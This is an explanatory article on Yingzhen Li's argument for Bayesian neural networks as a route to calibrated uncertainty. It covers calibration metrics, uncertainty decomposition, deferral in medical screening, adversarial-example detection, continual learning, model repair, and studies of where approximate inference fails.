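# Yingzhen Li on calibrated uncertainty and trustworthy AI

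## What does Yingzhen Li argue, and what is calibrated uncertainty?

Yingzhen Li is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks can accurately estimate their own uncertainty. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples. A network that classifies images or patient records outputs a probability for each possible answer, and the largest probability is its confidence. That confidence can be badly off even when the network is usually right. Li works on Bayesian statistical methods meant to make the confidence more accurate.

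Li earned a PhD in machine learning at Cambridge, became a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge, and is now an associate professor at Imperial College London, according to China Daily's *Female scientist blends empathy and ethics in algorithms* (2025). Idle writes in *DoC's research highlighted in AAAI 2023 New Faculty Highlights Program* that she joined Imperial in 2021, and describes an approach to reliable machine learning that combines Bayesian statistics with deep learning.

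### The argument

The argument runs through Li's talks and lectures, and it has four steps.

1. Models in use meet data unlike the data behind their training. Li, in *How accurate is the uncertainty estimate from your Bayesian neural networks?*, a 2019 talk to a workshop at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, asked whether the training data and the test data really follow the same distribution. By the time of a talk at the AAAI conference in 2023 the question had become an assertion. Li (2024), in *Robust and Adaptive Deep Learning via Bayesian Principles*, the published abstract of that talk, wrote that real-world environments "can be drastically different from the training settings".

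2. A model with one fixed set of weights can be confidently wrong on such data. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings fit the same training examples, and Li and Zhang, in *Advances in Approximate Inference*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, pointed out that these settings may give different predictions on new data. Ordinary training keeps one setting and discards the rest.

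3. People who rely on the model therefore need to know when it is unsure. Li and Zhang's slides name healthcare and autonomous driving, and state the purpose as "Inform end users when uncertain, for safe decision making".

4. Bayesian inference supplies that knowledge. It keeps many plausible settings of the weights and compares their predictions. Li, in *An Introduction to Bayesian Neural Networks*, a lecture with programming exercises, shows the sampled networks agreeing on familiar inputs and disagreeing on unfamiliar, noisy or deliberately manipulated ones. The disagreement is the warning.

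In the lecture, Li uses the phrase "confidently wrong answers" to describe a Bayesian method whose range of plausible weights has become too narrow. Li explains that such a method behaves much like a single set of weights. Li therefore counts overconfidence as a fault of ordinary networks, but also warns that a nominally Bayesian network can still be overconfident. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) also lists overconfidence among the inherent limitations of neural networks, along with opacity and vulnerability to adversarial attack.

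In the 2019 talk, Li also gave reasons for doubt other than a change in the data. Li asked the audience to compare fitting a network of 10,000 weights to 1,000 examples with fitting a network of a billion weights to the same examples. The data leave the second network far less constrained. Labels also contain errors. Li then asked whether anyone can expect 100% accuracy at 100% confidence, even when the training and test data match.

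Li's argument is about models that give wrong answers with no sign that they may be wrong, such as a classifier that misreads a scan at 99% confidence. It does not cover harmful uses of accurate, well-calibrated systems. It also does not cover a problem Li described to China Daily in October 2025, that image generators mostly draw a man when the user asks for a doctor or a CEO. She attributed this to bias in the underlying data.

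### Two claims, and how strongly Li words them

The four steps combine two claims, that high-risk uses require reliable uncertainty estimates and that Bayesian methods are the way to get them. Someone who accepts only the first could instead train several ordinary networks and average their predictions, or rescale a finished network's confidence until it matches the network's accuracy on held-out data.

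Li words the first claim as a necessity. In the AAAI abstract, models for healthcare and finance "need to be made reliable and trustworthy", and in the 2020 slides critical tasks "need uncertainty estimates". Li usually words the second claim as a recommendation, using the verb "advocate" in the AAAI abstract. In AUAI's *Tutorials*, the abstract of a 2025 tutorial that Li gave with Diana Cai of the Flatiron Institute calls Bayesian modelling "a principled framework for coherent inference and prediction under uncertainty". The 2020 tutorial's abstract, in NeurIPS's *(Track1) Advances in Approximate Inference*, has almost the same sentence. Both abstracts then immediately give the main difficulty, that nobody can compute the required quantities exactly. The strongest wording is in the title of a 2024 position paper, "Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI", which dblp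 lists with Li among its many authors.

Li's teaching is more cautious than that title. Li closed the 2019 talk by telling the audience to compute calibration metrics and choose an inference method carefully. The lecture's list of open problems includes whether the extra computation is worth it. Li recommends the approach but has seen it fail, and these doubts make the second claim much weaker than the first.

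### Calibration

In the 2019 talk, Li gave the standard definition of calibration: "Model prediction with 70% confidence should be correct 70% of the time". The definition applies to groups of predictions. A single 70% forecast can't be called calibrated or uncalibrated, since the event either happens or does not.

The usual way to put a number on it is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator takes a set of test predictions with known answers and sorts them into bins by confidence. Within each bin the evaluator computes the average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions. The ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

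ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × | accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ |

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 at 90% confidence and 400 at 60% confidence. It gets 80% of the first group right and 60% of the second. The first bin has a gap of 0.10 and a weight of 0.6, while the second has no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. All the error comes from overconfidence in the first bin, but the ECE would be the same if the model had been underconfident there by the same amount.

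A model can easily achieve a low ECE without being useful. If 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, but it is worthless for diagnosis because it doesn't separate one patient from another. A useful model must also distinguish between cases accurately.

The other weakness, which bears directly on Li's first step, is that ECE depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans at 90% confidence, half from new scanners and half from old ones, and gets all of the new scans and 80% of the old ones right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its ECE is zero. If a hospital with only old scanners then installs the model, confidence is still 90% but accuracy is 80%, giving an ECE of 0.10, even though the model's weights and its accuracy on each kind of scan haven't changed. Calibration on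 one distribution does not guarantee calibration on another, so a good score on a held-out test set does not by itself show that the model's confidence will be reliable on unfamiliar data. For that, its confidence has to fall on the particular inputs where it is less accurate.

### How a Bayesian neural network makes a prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any data come in. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which puts more probability on the values that explain the data well. To predict, one averages predictions over the posterior.

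For example, suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is unknown, and the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The coin is flipped once and lands heads. The value that best fits this result is 1, so a method that keeps only the best fit predicts heads with complete confidence on every later flip. The posterior favours high values but still gives some probability to the coin being fair or mostly landing tails. Averaging over the posterior gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip.

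In a neural network the weights W take the place of the coin's unknown chance of heads. Li's lecture uses a classifier that maps an animal photograph x to a label y and outputs the probabilities p(y | x, W). Ordinary training looks for the one W that makes the training labels most probable. The Bayesian version puts a prior p(W) on the weights, commonly a bell curve centred on zero for each, and combines it with the training data D:

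p(W | D) ∝ p(W) × p(D | W)

The prediction for a new photograph is then the average of p(y | x, W) over all settings of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

If the true weights came from the prior and the labels followed the model, these averaged predictions would be calibrated by construction. This is the basis for calling the method "principled". Neither condition is guaranteed for a real network. Researchers often choose the bell-curve prior by default, and Li's lecture lists whether it is the right one as an open question.

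The posterior over millions of weights is also impossible to compute exactly, so practitioners use approximate inference. Li breaks this into three operations. The first is to choose a manageable family of distributions q(W), for instance one that treats the weights as independent, each with its own mean and variance. The second is to fit q to the posterior, which the lecture's main method does by maximising an objective that rises as q explains the training data better and falls as q moves away from the prior. The third is to predict by drawing K sets of weights at random from q, running the input through each of the K networks and averaging the outputs.

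If the approximation q is too narrow, the sampled networks are nearly identical, so their agreement on a strange input is uninformative, while a q that is too wide makes the network less accurate even on ordinary inputs. Much of the 2019 talk concerned the first problem, in which approximations with independent weights underestimate the uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of training data. The independent-weights version also stores two numbers for every weight, and each prediction takes K passes through the network where an ordinary model needs one. Arbel and colleagues describe the Bayesian view as a commonly cited path to trustworthy AI that often requires significant extra computation.

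### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A 50/50 prediction can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty, which Li explains with a coin in both the 2019 talk and the lecture. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as in the question "How much do I believe the coin is fair?", and more flips reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, as in the question "What's the next coin flip outcome?", and it remains no matter how many earlier flips have been observed.

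A Bayesian network lets one calculate the two separately. The measure is entropy, which for a set of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one answer has probability 1, and largest when all answers are equally likely. With two possible answers and natural logarithms the maximum is 0.693, in units called nats. The total uncertainty of the averaged prediction then divides exactly:

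entropy of the averaged prediction = mutual information between label and weights + average entropy of the individual networks' predictions

The last term is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains in each network's predictions even if its weights are correct. The mutual information is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree. In practice, one obtains it by subtracting the aleatoric term from the total. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the standard decomposition and traces it to work by Depeweg and colleagues.

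If two sampled networks both output 50/50 for a photograph that shows either a cat or a dog, their average is also 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each network on its own also has an entropy of 0.693, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the ambiguity of the photograph. If one network instead gives 99% to cat and the other 99% to dog, the average and total are the same, but each network has an entropy of only 0.056, which leaves about 0.637 nats of epistemic uncertainty. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell whether to get a better photograph, which the first case needs, or more training data, which might well settle the second.

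The same arithmetic illustrates Li's claim that data reduce epistemic uncertainty. If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value, the prediction before the first flip is 50/50, and the total uncertainty of 0.693 nats divides into 0.5 aleatoric and 0.193 epistemic. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the prediction and the total are unchanged, but the epistemic part has shrunk to about 0.0005. Li adds in the lecture that, when the posterior is exact, the epistemic term is the amount by which learning the new input's true label would change the posterior, averaged over the model's predictions for that label.

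These quantities are harder to check than to compute. Li told the 2019 workshop that existing metrics such as ECE assess only total uncertainty. Testing an aleatoric estimate requires labels from several experts for the same case, so that the estimate can be compared with their spread. Epistemic uncertainty matters most to Li's argument but has the weakest test. Li called it much harder to evaluate and offered only a qualitative check, that it should be low near the training data and high far away.

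The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how one sets up the problem. Li's group has applied the distinction to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) define epistemic uncertainty as a lack of examples in the prompt, whereas for an image classifier it would be a lack of training data. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes limits of the model's internal representations, so better modelling could reduce epistemic uncertainty, as could more evidence. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), language models also have sources of uncertainty that fit neither category, including ambiguous inputs, diverging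 chains of reasoning and the random choice of words during generation. A clarifying question would resolve an ambiguous prompt, for example, even though the uncertainty looks aleatoric.

Li's 2019 coin example included a third question that the later lecture leaves out, "Am I still flipping the same coin?" This question is about distribution shift, and the entropy formula has no term for it. If somebody swaps the coin after a thousand flips, the epistemic term stays near zero even though the prediction may be worthless. A neural network has one advantage over the coin-flipper because it predicts from an input, and an input unlike the training data can make the sampled networks' predictions diverge. The warning in Li's fourth step depends on that divergence.

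## How would uncertainty estimates make a deployed model safer?

Li's 2023 abstract lists robust prediction, continual learning and the repair of model failures as applications of accurate uncertainty estimates. The lecture adds the detection of manipulated inputs. Some of these uses only warn people not to rely on the model, which falls short of the "robust and adaptive" models Li calls for in the abstract. For example, a model that flags a scan as unfamiliar may still misread it. Continual learning and repair go further by changing the model.

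### Deferring to a person

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data the model was trained on, such as a scan from a new type of machine. A Bayesian network can pass such inputs to a person in four steps.

1. Run the input through several networks sampled from the approximate posterior. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses 30 such passes to grade each photograph for eye disease.
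2. Turn the outputs into one uncertainty score, such as the mutual information or the total entropy.
3. Set a threshold on held-out cases with known answers, depending on how many cases people have time to review.
4. Accept the model's answer below the threshold and hand the case over above it.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) tests models by referring a growing share of the images they are most uncertain about to an expert and scoring the models on the rest. The images are familiar, shifted or a mixture of the two. A model can do well on this test even if it can't read unfamiliar images, as long as it refers them.

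A small study of the same disease shows the tradeoff between making fewer errors and deferring more cases. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, kept a large pretrained retinal network fixed and trained several kinds of final layer for it. The most successful was a simplified version of SNGP, an approximately Bayesian layer meant to be less certain far from the training data. On 366 photographs from the APTOS dataset, 154 of which showed disease that needed a specialist, the model missed 3 cases and raised 30 false alarms. Mardhani then deferred the 73 photographs with the highest entropy. Among the remaining 293, the model missed no cases and raised 14 false alarms.

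Deferral therefore removed 19 errors from the automated decisions but required 73 reviews. The model had been right about the other 54 photographs. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, this works out to about four reviews for each error avoided, or 24 for each missed case avoided. Three missed cases are also too few to show that the true miss rate has fallen to zero.

Mardhani also eliminated the missed cases without deferral, by having the same model flag disease at a probability of 20%. This produced 67 false alarms, so the model would have sent 221 patients to a specialist. With deferral, it would have sent 143, and a person would have looked at another 73 photographs, for a total of 216. The number of patients needing human attention is almost the same, but deferral saves specialist appointments because a second look at a photograph is enough for some patients.

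This benefit may not depend on Bayesian inference. With two possible answers, entropy depends only on the averaged probability, so deferring by entropy means deferring the photographs closest to 50/50. An ordinary network also outputs a probability, so it can defer the same way. On a second dataset, DDR, Mardhani retrained a Bayesian final layer, which missed 129 cases before any deferral. Deferring a fifth of the photographs by entropy reduced the misses to 72, while deferring by mutual information, a measure specific to sampled networks, reduced them to 83.

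Mardhani also tested the APTOS-trained SNGP model on DDR without retraining it, the situation Li's argument addresses. The model missed 616 of 844 cases. Deferring the most uncertain fifth by entropy left 519 missed cases, more than the average of about 493 expected from deferring a random fifth. Mardhani cautions that this result applies to one simplified implementation, but it adds to doubts that Bayesian networks reliably flag out-of-distribution inputs.

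Deferral has worked better in a larger study where the kind of data did not change. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past screening exams. Sarah Verboom and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the exams and tested them on the other half. The model alone decided the 38% of exams on which it was most certain, and two radiologists read each of the others. This approach found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when radiologists read every exam, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 23.9. The model missed one cancer that radiologists had found, on an exam that it classed as certain.

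The uncertainty score in that study was the entropy of the model's average malignancy score for the most suspicious region. Computing it doesn't require a posterior over the weights. Both halves of the data came from the same screening programme in Utrecht, so the result shows that deferral can save work on familiar inputs, but not that it catches unfamiliar ones.

Deferral also requires someone to defer to, and a driverless car may have nobody who can take over in time. Even in a clinic, deferring a scan does not make the model any better at reading it.

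### Detecting adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Li's lecture proposes detecting these examples by setting a threshold on a Bayesian network's uncertainty. This should work if adversarial examples count as out-of-distribution data and Bayesian networks become uncertain on such data.

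Li has students test this hypothesis by attacking several trained networks and computing total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each input. The score is the highest detection rate at any threshold that gives false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary inputs. Even 5% can be a heavy burden, because a service that receives 10,000 ordinary inputs a day could raise 500 false alarms, however few attacks it faces.

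Earlier experiments gave the hypothesis some support. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. If dropout stays on during prediction, each pass uses a different reduced network, and one can treat these networks as samples from an approximate posterior.

The usual way of fitting such a posterior makes it too narrow. Standard variational inference, the main method in Li's lecture, penalises the approximation q for putting probability where the true posterior p has none. It does not penalise q for leaving out settings of the weights that p considers plausible. Li and Gal replaced this objective with one based on alpha-divergences:

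D_α[p‖q] = (1 − ∫ p(W)^α q(W)^(1−α) dW) / (α(1−α))

As α approaches 0, the objective becomes the standard one. At α = 1 it penalises omissions instead, and α = 0.5 is a compromise. Li and Gal reworked the method so that a programmer can apply it to an existing dropout network by changing the loss function and running several passes during training.

A larger α preserves disagreement between sampled networks because training puts less pressure on them to agree. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label. With α near 0, the loss is the average of their separate log losses, 1.20. With α = 1, it is the log loss of their average probability, 0.5, which is 0.69.

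Li and Gal attacked networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One attack changed every pixel by a fixed amount, in the direction that most reduced the network's confidence in its answer. An ordinary network gave the wrong label with high confidence to a digit that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but with high entropy, which rose as the changes grew. They also lost less accuracy than the ordinary network, especially with α = 1.

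A second attack altered the other digits step by step so that the network would classify them as zeros. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. When they became confident, the altered images looked like zeros to a person too.

Li and Gal present these results as curves and example images, without giving a detection rate at a fixed level of false alarms. They discuss epistemic uncertainty, but the curves show the entropy of the averaged prediction, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. They compared against a single ordinary network, so the results do not show whether averaging several ordinary networks would have worked as well. Li and Gal call the results initial and note that some attacks deliberately keep the altered image close to the training data. The lecture's hypothesis gives no reason to expect a warning in that case.

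Neither of their attacks was designed to evade an uncertainty detector. Attacks that are designed to do so generally weaken defences of this kind. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner bypassed. It also cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly. The defences NIST considers most promising, none of which needs a posterior over weights, are training on adversarial examples, averaging predictions over random noise added to the input, and formal verification.

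Uncertainty estimates can still catch cruder attacks. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, built from several models, that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. That figure leaves out any attacks that the detector confidently misclassified.

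### Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

The labels that people give to deferred cases can become training data. But a network that trains only on new cases tends to lose accuracy on old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Li told the 2019 workshop that continual learning, in which tasks arrive one after another, requires epistemic uncertainty because the model has to balance learning future tasks against remembering earlier ones.

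Bayes' rule offers a way to strike that balance, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, point out. The posterior after one dataset becomes the prior for the next:

p(W | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(W | D₁) × p(D₂ | W)

With exact inference, learning in stages gives the same posterior as learning from all the data at once. For example, if every probability of heads is considered equally likely at the start and a coin lands heads and then tails, the predicted chance of heads on the next flip is 50%, whether the learner updates after each flip or on both together. The learner doesn't need to keep the first result after updating on it, because the posterior already contains its evidence.

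A neural network needs an approximation. Variational continual learning (VCL) uses the one with independent weights, known as the mean-field approximation. For each new task, VCL maximises

average log-probability of the new labels − KL(new q ‖ old q)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. If a weight's variance stays the same, moving its mean by δ costs δ²/(2σ²), where σ is its standard deviation. Moving a weight by 0.5 costs 12.5 if earlier tasks left it with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.125 if its standard deviation is 1. Weights that mattered to earlier tasks therefore stay nearly fixed, while the others are free to change.

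Each update is approximate, so errors can build up over a series of tasks. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested a version that stores a few examples from each task (a coreset) and revisits them before making predictions.

They ran three tests with classifiers. Permuted MNIST has ten tasks, each with the pixels of the digit images scrambled in a different fixed way. Split MNIST has five tasks, and in each the network has to distinguish two digits. Split notMNIST has the same setup, but with letters in many fonts. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks after the last one.

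| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | 90% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| VCL with a coreset | 93% | 98.4% | 96% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 98.9% | 94% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 84% | 63.1% | 71% |
| Laplace propagation | 82% | 61.2% | 63% |

Synaptic intelligence beats plain VCL on both split tests, where random guessing would score 50%. It keeps a single value for each weight and a score for how important that weight was to earlier tasks, and it does not average predictions over a posterior. Elastic weight consolidation and Laplace propagation both derive from a Bayesian approximation, yet they did worst. Most of the protection against forgetting seems to come from identifying accurately which weights should not change, and Bayesian inference is one way to do that.

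VCL has a practical advantage because its objective has no setting to tune. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the penalty strength of the competing methods, which is awkward when later tasks have not yet arrived. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) later reported much better results for VCL on the two MNIST tests. It also found that the mean-field approximation prunes the network, leaving parts unused.

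Continual learning goes beyond detecting new inputs by training the model to answer them. These tests of classifiers measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether a network's confidence stays calibrated after several updates.

### Repairing a trained model

A model sometimes fails because of its training data, for instance when somebody has mislabelled a group of images. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022), which Li co-authored, treats repair as continual learning in reverse. The method starts from a set of failures and their correct labels, finds the training examples that contributed to them, and removes their influence from the model.

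The direct way to find the culprits would be to retrain the model without each possible group of training examples, which would take far too long. Tanno and colleagues instead update the model once on the failures and see which training examples it now predicts less well. For a training example z, the score is

r(z) = average log p(z | W) before the update − average log p(z | W) after it

A positive score means the example conflicts with the corrected failures. Suppose a training image of a 7 is labeled 1, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.3 after the model learns from other misread 7s, the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, which makes the image suspect.

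To remove a set of culprits C, one divides their evidence out of the posterior:

p(W | D without C) ∝ p(W | D) / p(C | W)

Tanno and colleagues adapted elastic weight consolidation for both steps. The deletion step makes the labels of the harmful training examples less probable while penalising changes to weights that matter for the rest of the data.

They tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after deliberately swapping labels between similar classes such as cats and dogs. They used half of the resulting failures to find the examples that caused them, and the other half to test whether the repair carried over to new cases. The method found mislabelled examples sooner than two existing techniques. Briefly retraining the model without the examples the method had identified gave the largest gain on the failures, with no loss elsewhere.

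The method also mostly ignored images with random noise added to their pixels. This was sensible, because removing all the noisy images and retraining fixed few of the failures.

The deletion step had more mixed results. On MNIST, it fixed more failures than an existing deletion method for the same loss of accuracy on other images. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy on the failures was 5% higher, but its best accuracy on the remaining images was slightly lower.

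Although Li's abstract presents repair as an application of accurate uncertainty estimates, the version that Tanno and colleagues tested keeps a single setting of the weights before and after each update. They used Bayesian reasoning to derive the formulas and the penalty on changing important weights, but the repaired model does not average over a posterior. They also used ordinary further training on the cleaned data as the upper reference point for their deletion method. That simple approach works well once someone has found the bad examples, if the rest of the training data are still available. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on repairing networks with small patches, lists retraining, changing the weights directly and patching as the main repair methods, and all three can work on an ordinary network.

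## How accurate are the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks?

Li's argument relies on sampled networks disagreeing about inputs unlike the training data. They can disagree too little, either because the approximate posterior leaves out disagreement that the exact posterior contains or because the exact posterior is itself too confident. Li co-wrote one of the main studies of these approximations.

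### Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout

Mean-field variational inference fits an independent bell curve to each weight by repeating four steps.

1. Draw a random number ε for each weight and set the weight to its mean plus ε times its standard deviation.
2. Run some training examples through the resulting network and measure how improbable it makes their labels.
3. Add a penalty that grows as the bell curves move away from the prior.
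4. Adjust the means and standard deviations to reduce the total.

Random changes to an important weight make the network fit the data worse, so step 2 shrinks that weight's standard deviation. The penalty in step 3 pulls it back towards the prior.

In their tests on adversarial examples, Li and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units with a fixed probability instead of learning standard deviations. A penalty on large weights acts as the prior.

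Both methods are cheap because the randomness in one weight or unit is independent of the randomness in the others.

### What independent weights cannot express

Foong, Burt, Li and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that this independence limits the predictions. Their first two theorems cover fully connected networks with one numerical output and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. V[f(x)] is the variance of the sampled networks' outputs at input x.

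- **Mean-field.** Let r be a point on the straight line between inputs p and q. Suppose that the line passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than p and q are. Or suppose that the line crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one input feature is zero, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. In either case, V[f(r)] ≤ V[f(p)] + V[f(q)].
- **Monte Carlo dropout.** If the inputs themselves are never dropped, V[f(x)] is a convex function of x. No point on a line between two inputs can then have a higher variance than both ends.

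Suppose there are clusters of data on either side of the origin, and the standard deviation of the network's output is 0.1 at each. At the origin, the standard deviation can be at most 0.14 with the mean-field approximation and at most 0.1 with dropout, however far away the clusters are. A better optimiser or a different prior can't raise these limits, because the theorems hold for every setting of the means, variances and dropout rate.

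Li's intuitive explanation in the 2019 talk was that fitting the data forces the weights' standard deviations to be small, and that uncertainty between clusters of data requires correlated weights.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the data lie at x = −1 and x = 1, and the correct output at both is 0. Three hidden units compute ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). With output weights of 1, −2 and 1, the network outputs 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and 1 at x = 0. If all three weights are multiplied by the same random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, every sampled network still fits the data perfectly, but their outputs at x = 0 have a standard deviation of 1.

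This works only because the weights are correlated. If they vary independently, with variances v₁, v₂ and v₃, the output variance is v₁ at x = 0 and 4v₁ + v₂ at x = 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at x = 1, it can then be at most 0.05 at x = 0, where there are no data.

The theorems alone do not show that the approximations are wrong, since some exact posteriors also have convex variance. Foong and colleagues therefore compared mean-field inference and dropout with two references on a small dataset with two clusters. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that converges on the exact posterior. The other was exact inference in a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a Bayesian network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. The two references gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field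 inference and dropout estimated no more uncertainty between the clusters than at the data.

### Deeper networks

With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that both approximations can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function as closely as desired over a bounded region of inputs. In the mean-field construction, one unit in the second hidden layer controls the mean. Another unit outputs the desired standard deviation at each input, and the network multiplies it by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

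In the talk, Li posed the remaining problem as a question, "Can BNN training methods find it?" In the experiments they generally did not. The deeper networks' standard deviations between the clusters were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from weights that already gave suitable uncertainty there, training removed it. This means the problem is at least partly due to the training objective.

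They also tested whether this matters in practice, using a naval propulsion dataset of 11,934 examples. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one for which the model's predictive variance was highest. The table compares the resulting test errors with those from choosing examples at random. A model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1.

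| Method | One hidden layer: chosen / random | Four hidden layers: chosen / random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference (Gaussian process) | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

Using exact uncertainty to choose examples cut the error by about two thirds. With one hidden layer, using approximate uncertainty was worse than choosing at random, because the mean-field model never selected examples from many of the clusters, including all those closest to the origin. With four layers, it was about as good as choosing at random.

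Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend the mean-field approximation for deep networks. They argue that only the distribution over predictions matters, and that depth can create the correlations that the approximation leaves out. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by a random weight a, and the next multiplies the result by b₁ for one output and b₂ for another, the overall multipliers are ab₁ and ab₂. These are generally correlated even if a, b₁ and b₂ are independent, because both contain a. Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a network without ReLUs, every pair of overall multipliers can be correlated if there are at least three layers of weights. They also proved that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match essentially any smooth predictive distribution.

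They acknowledge that this proof does not show that variational inference will find the right weights, a gap their experiments address indirectly. In networks of about 1,000 weights, they used HMC to sample the posterior and measured how much accuracy is lost by approximating it with a bell curve that treats the weights as independent rather than correlated. The loss was large in shallow networks and nearly zero in deep ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, independent and correlated versions of a method called SWAG performed about equally well.

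Farquhar and colleagues also cite similar accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, but the calibration results there are less favourable to their case. SWAG had a lower expected calibration error with correlated weights than with independent ones, at 0.020 against 0.046 in one network and 0.028 against 0.057 in another. A different mean-field method had a lower error than a correlated method, 0.029 against 0.080, but those two methods also differ in how they train.

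The two groups mostly agree on the mathematics, and Farquhar and colleagues accept the theorems about networks with one hidden layer. The groups disagree about what to test. Foong and colleagues reply that they compare the approximate predictions with the exact ones, whereas Farquhar and colleagues look at benchmark performance and at the weights. Good results on ordinary test images don't show how a network behaves in the gaps between training data, and Li's argument depends on that behavior.

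### The prior and unfamiliar inputs

Even exact inference would not guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) give a counterexample in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* Suppose the prior allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, the posterior is certain about the other everywhere, including at inputs nothing like the data. The posterior stays uncertain at unfamiliar inputs only if the prior includes functions that agree on the training data but differ at those inputs.

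A network's architecture and the prior on its weights together determine its prior over functions. Henning and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with different priors over functions. A common choice, the RBF kernel, starts with equal uncertainty everywhere, and data reduce it only nearby, so high uncertainty marks inputs far from the data. The prior that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network starts with unequal uncertainty, and its variance depended much less closely on where the data were. HMC on ordinary-sized networks gave similar results. These results refute the assumption that Bayesian networks always detect unfamiliar inputs, but the problems were low-dimensional, so the results do not show how often the networks fail on images.

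Newer evidence is more favorable to the Bayesian approach when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained classifiers on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian networks' scores were better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than the corresponding scores from ordinary networks.

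The prior can also make the predictions themselves worse. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 specialised chips to approximate the exact posterior of a 20-layer image classifier as closely as they could. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, averaging over 720 networks sampled by HMC was more accurate than using a single network or averaging 50 separately trained ones. But on corrupted versions of the images, HMC did worst of all the methods tested.

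In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that on heavily pixelated images, the HMC average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network. This low accuracy would matter less for Li's argument if the network were suitably uncertain about its mistakes. But in the earlier study HMC also did badly on log-likelihood, which heavily penalises giving the true label a low probability.

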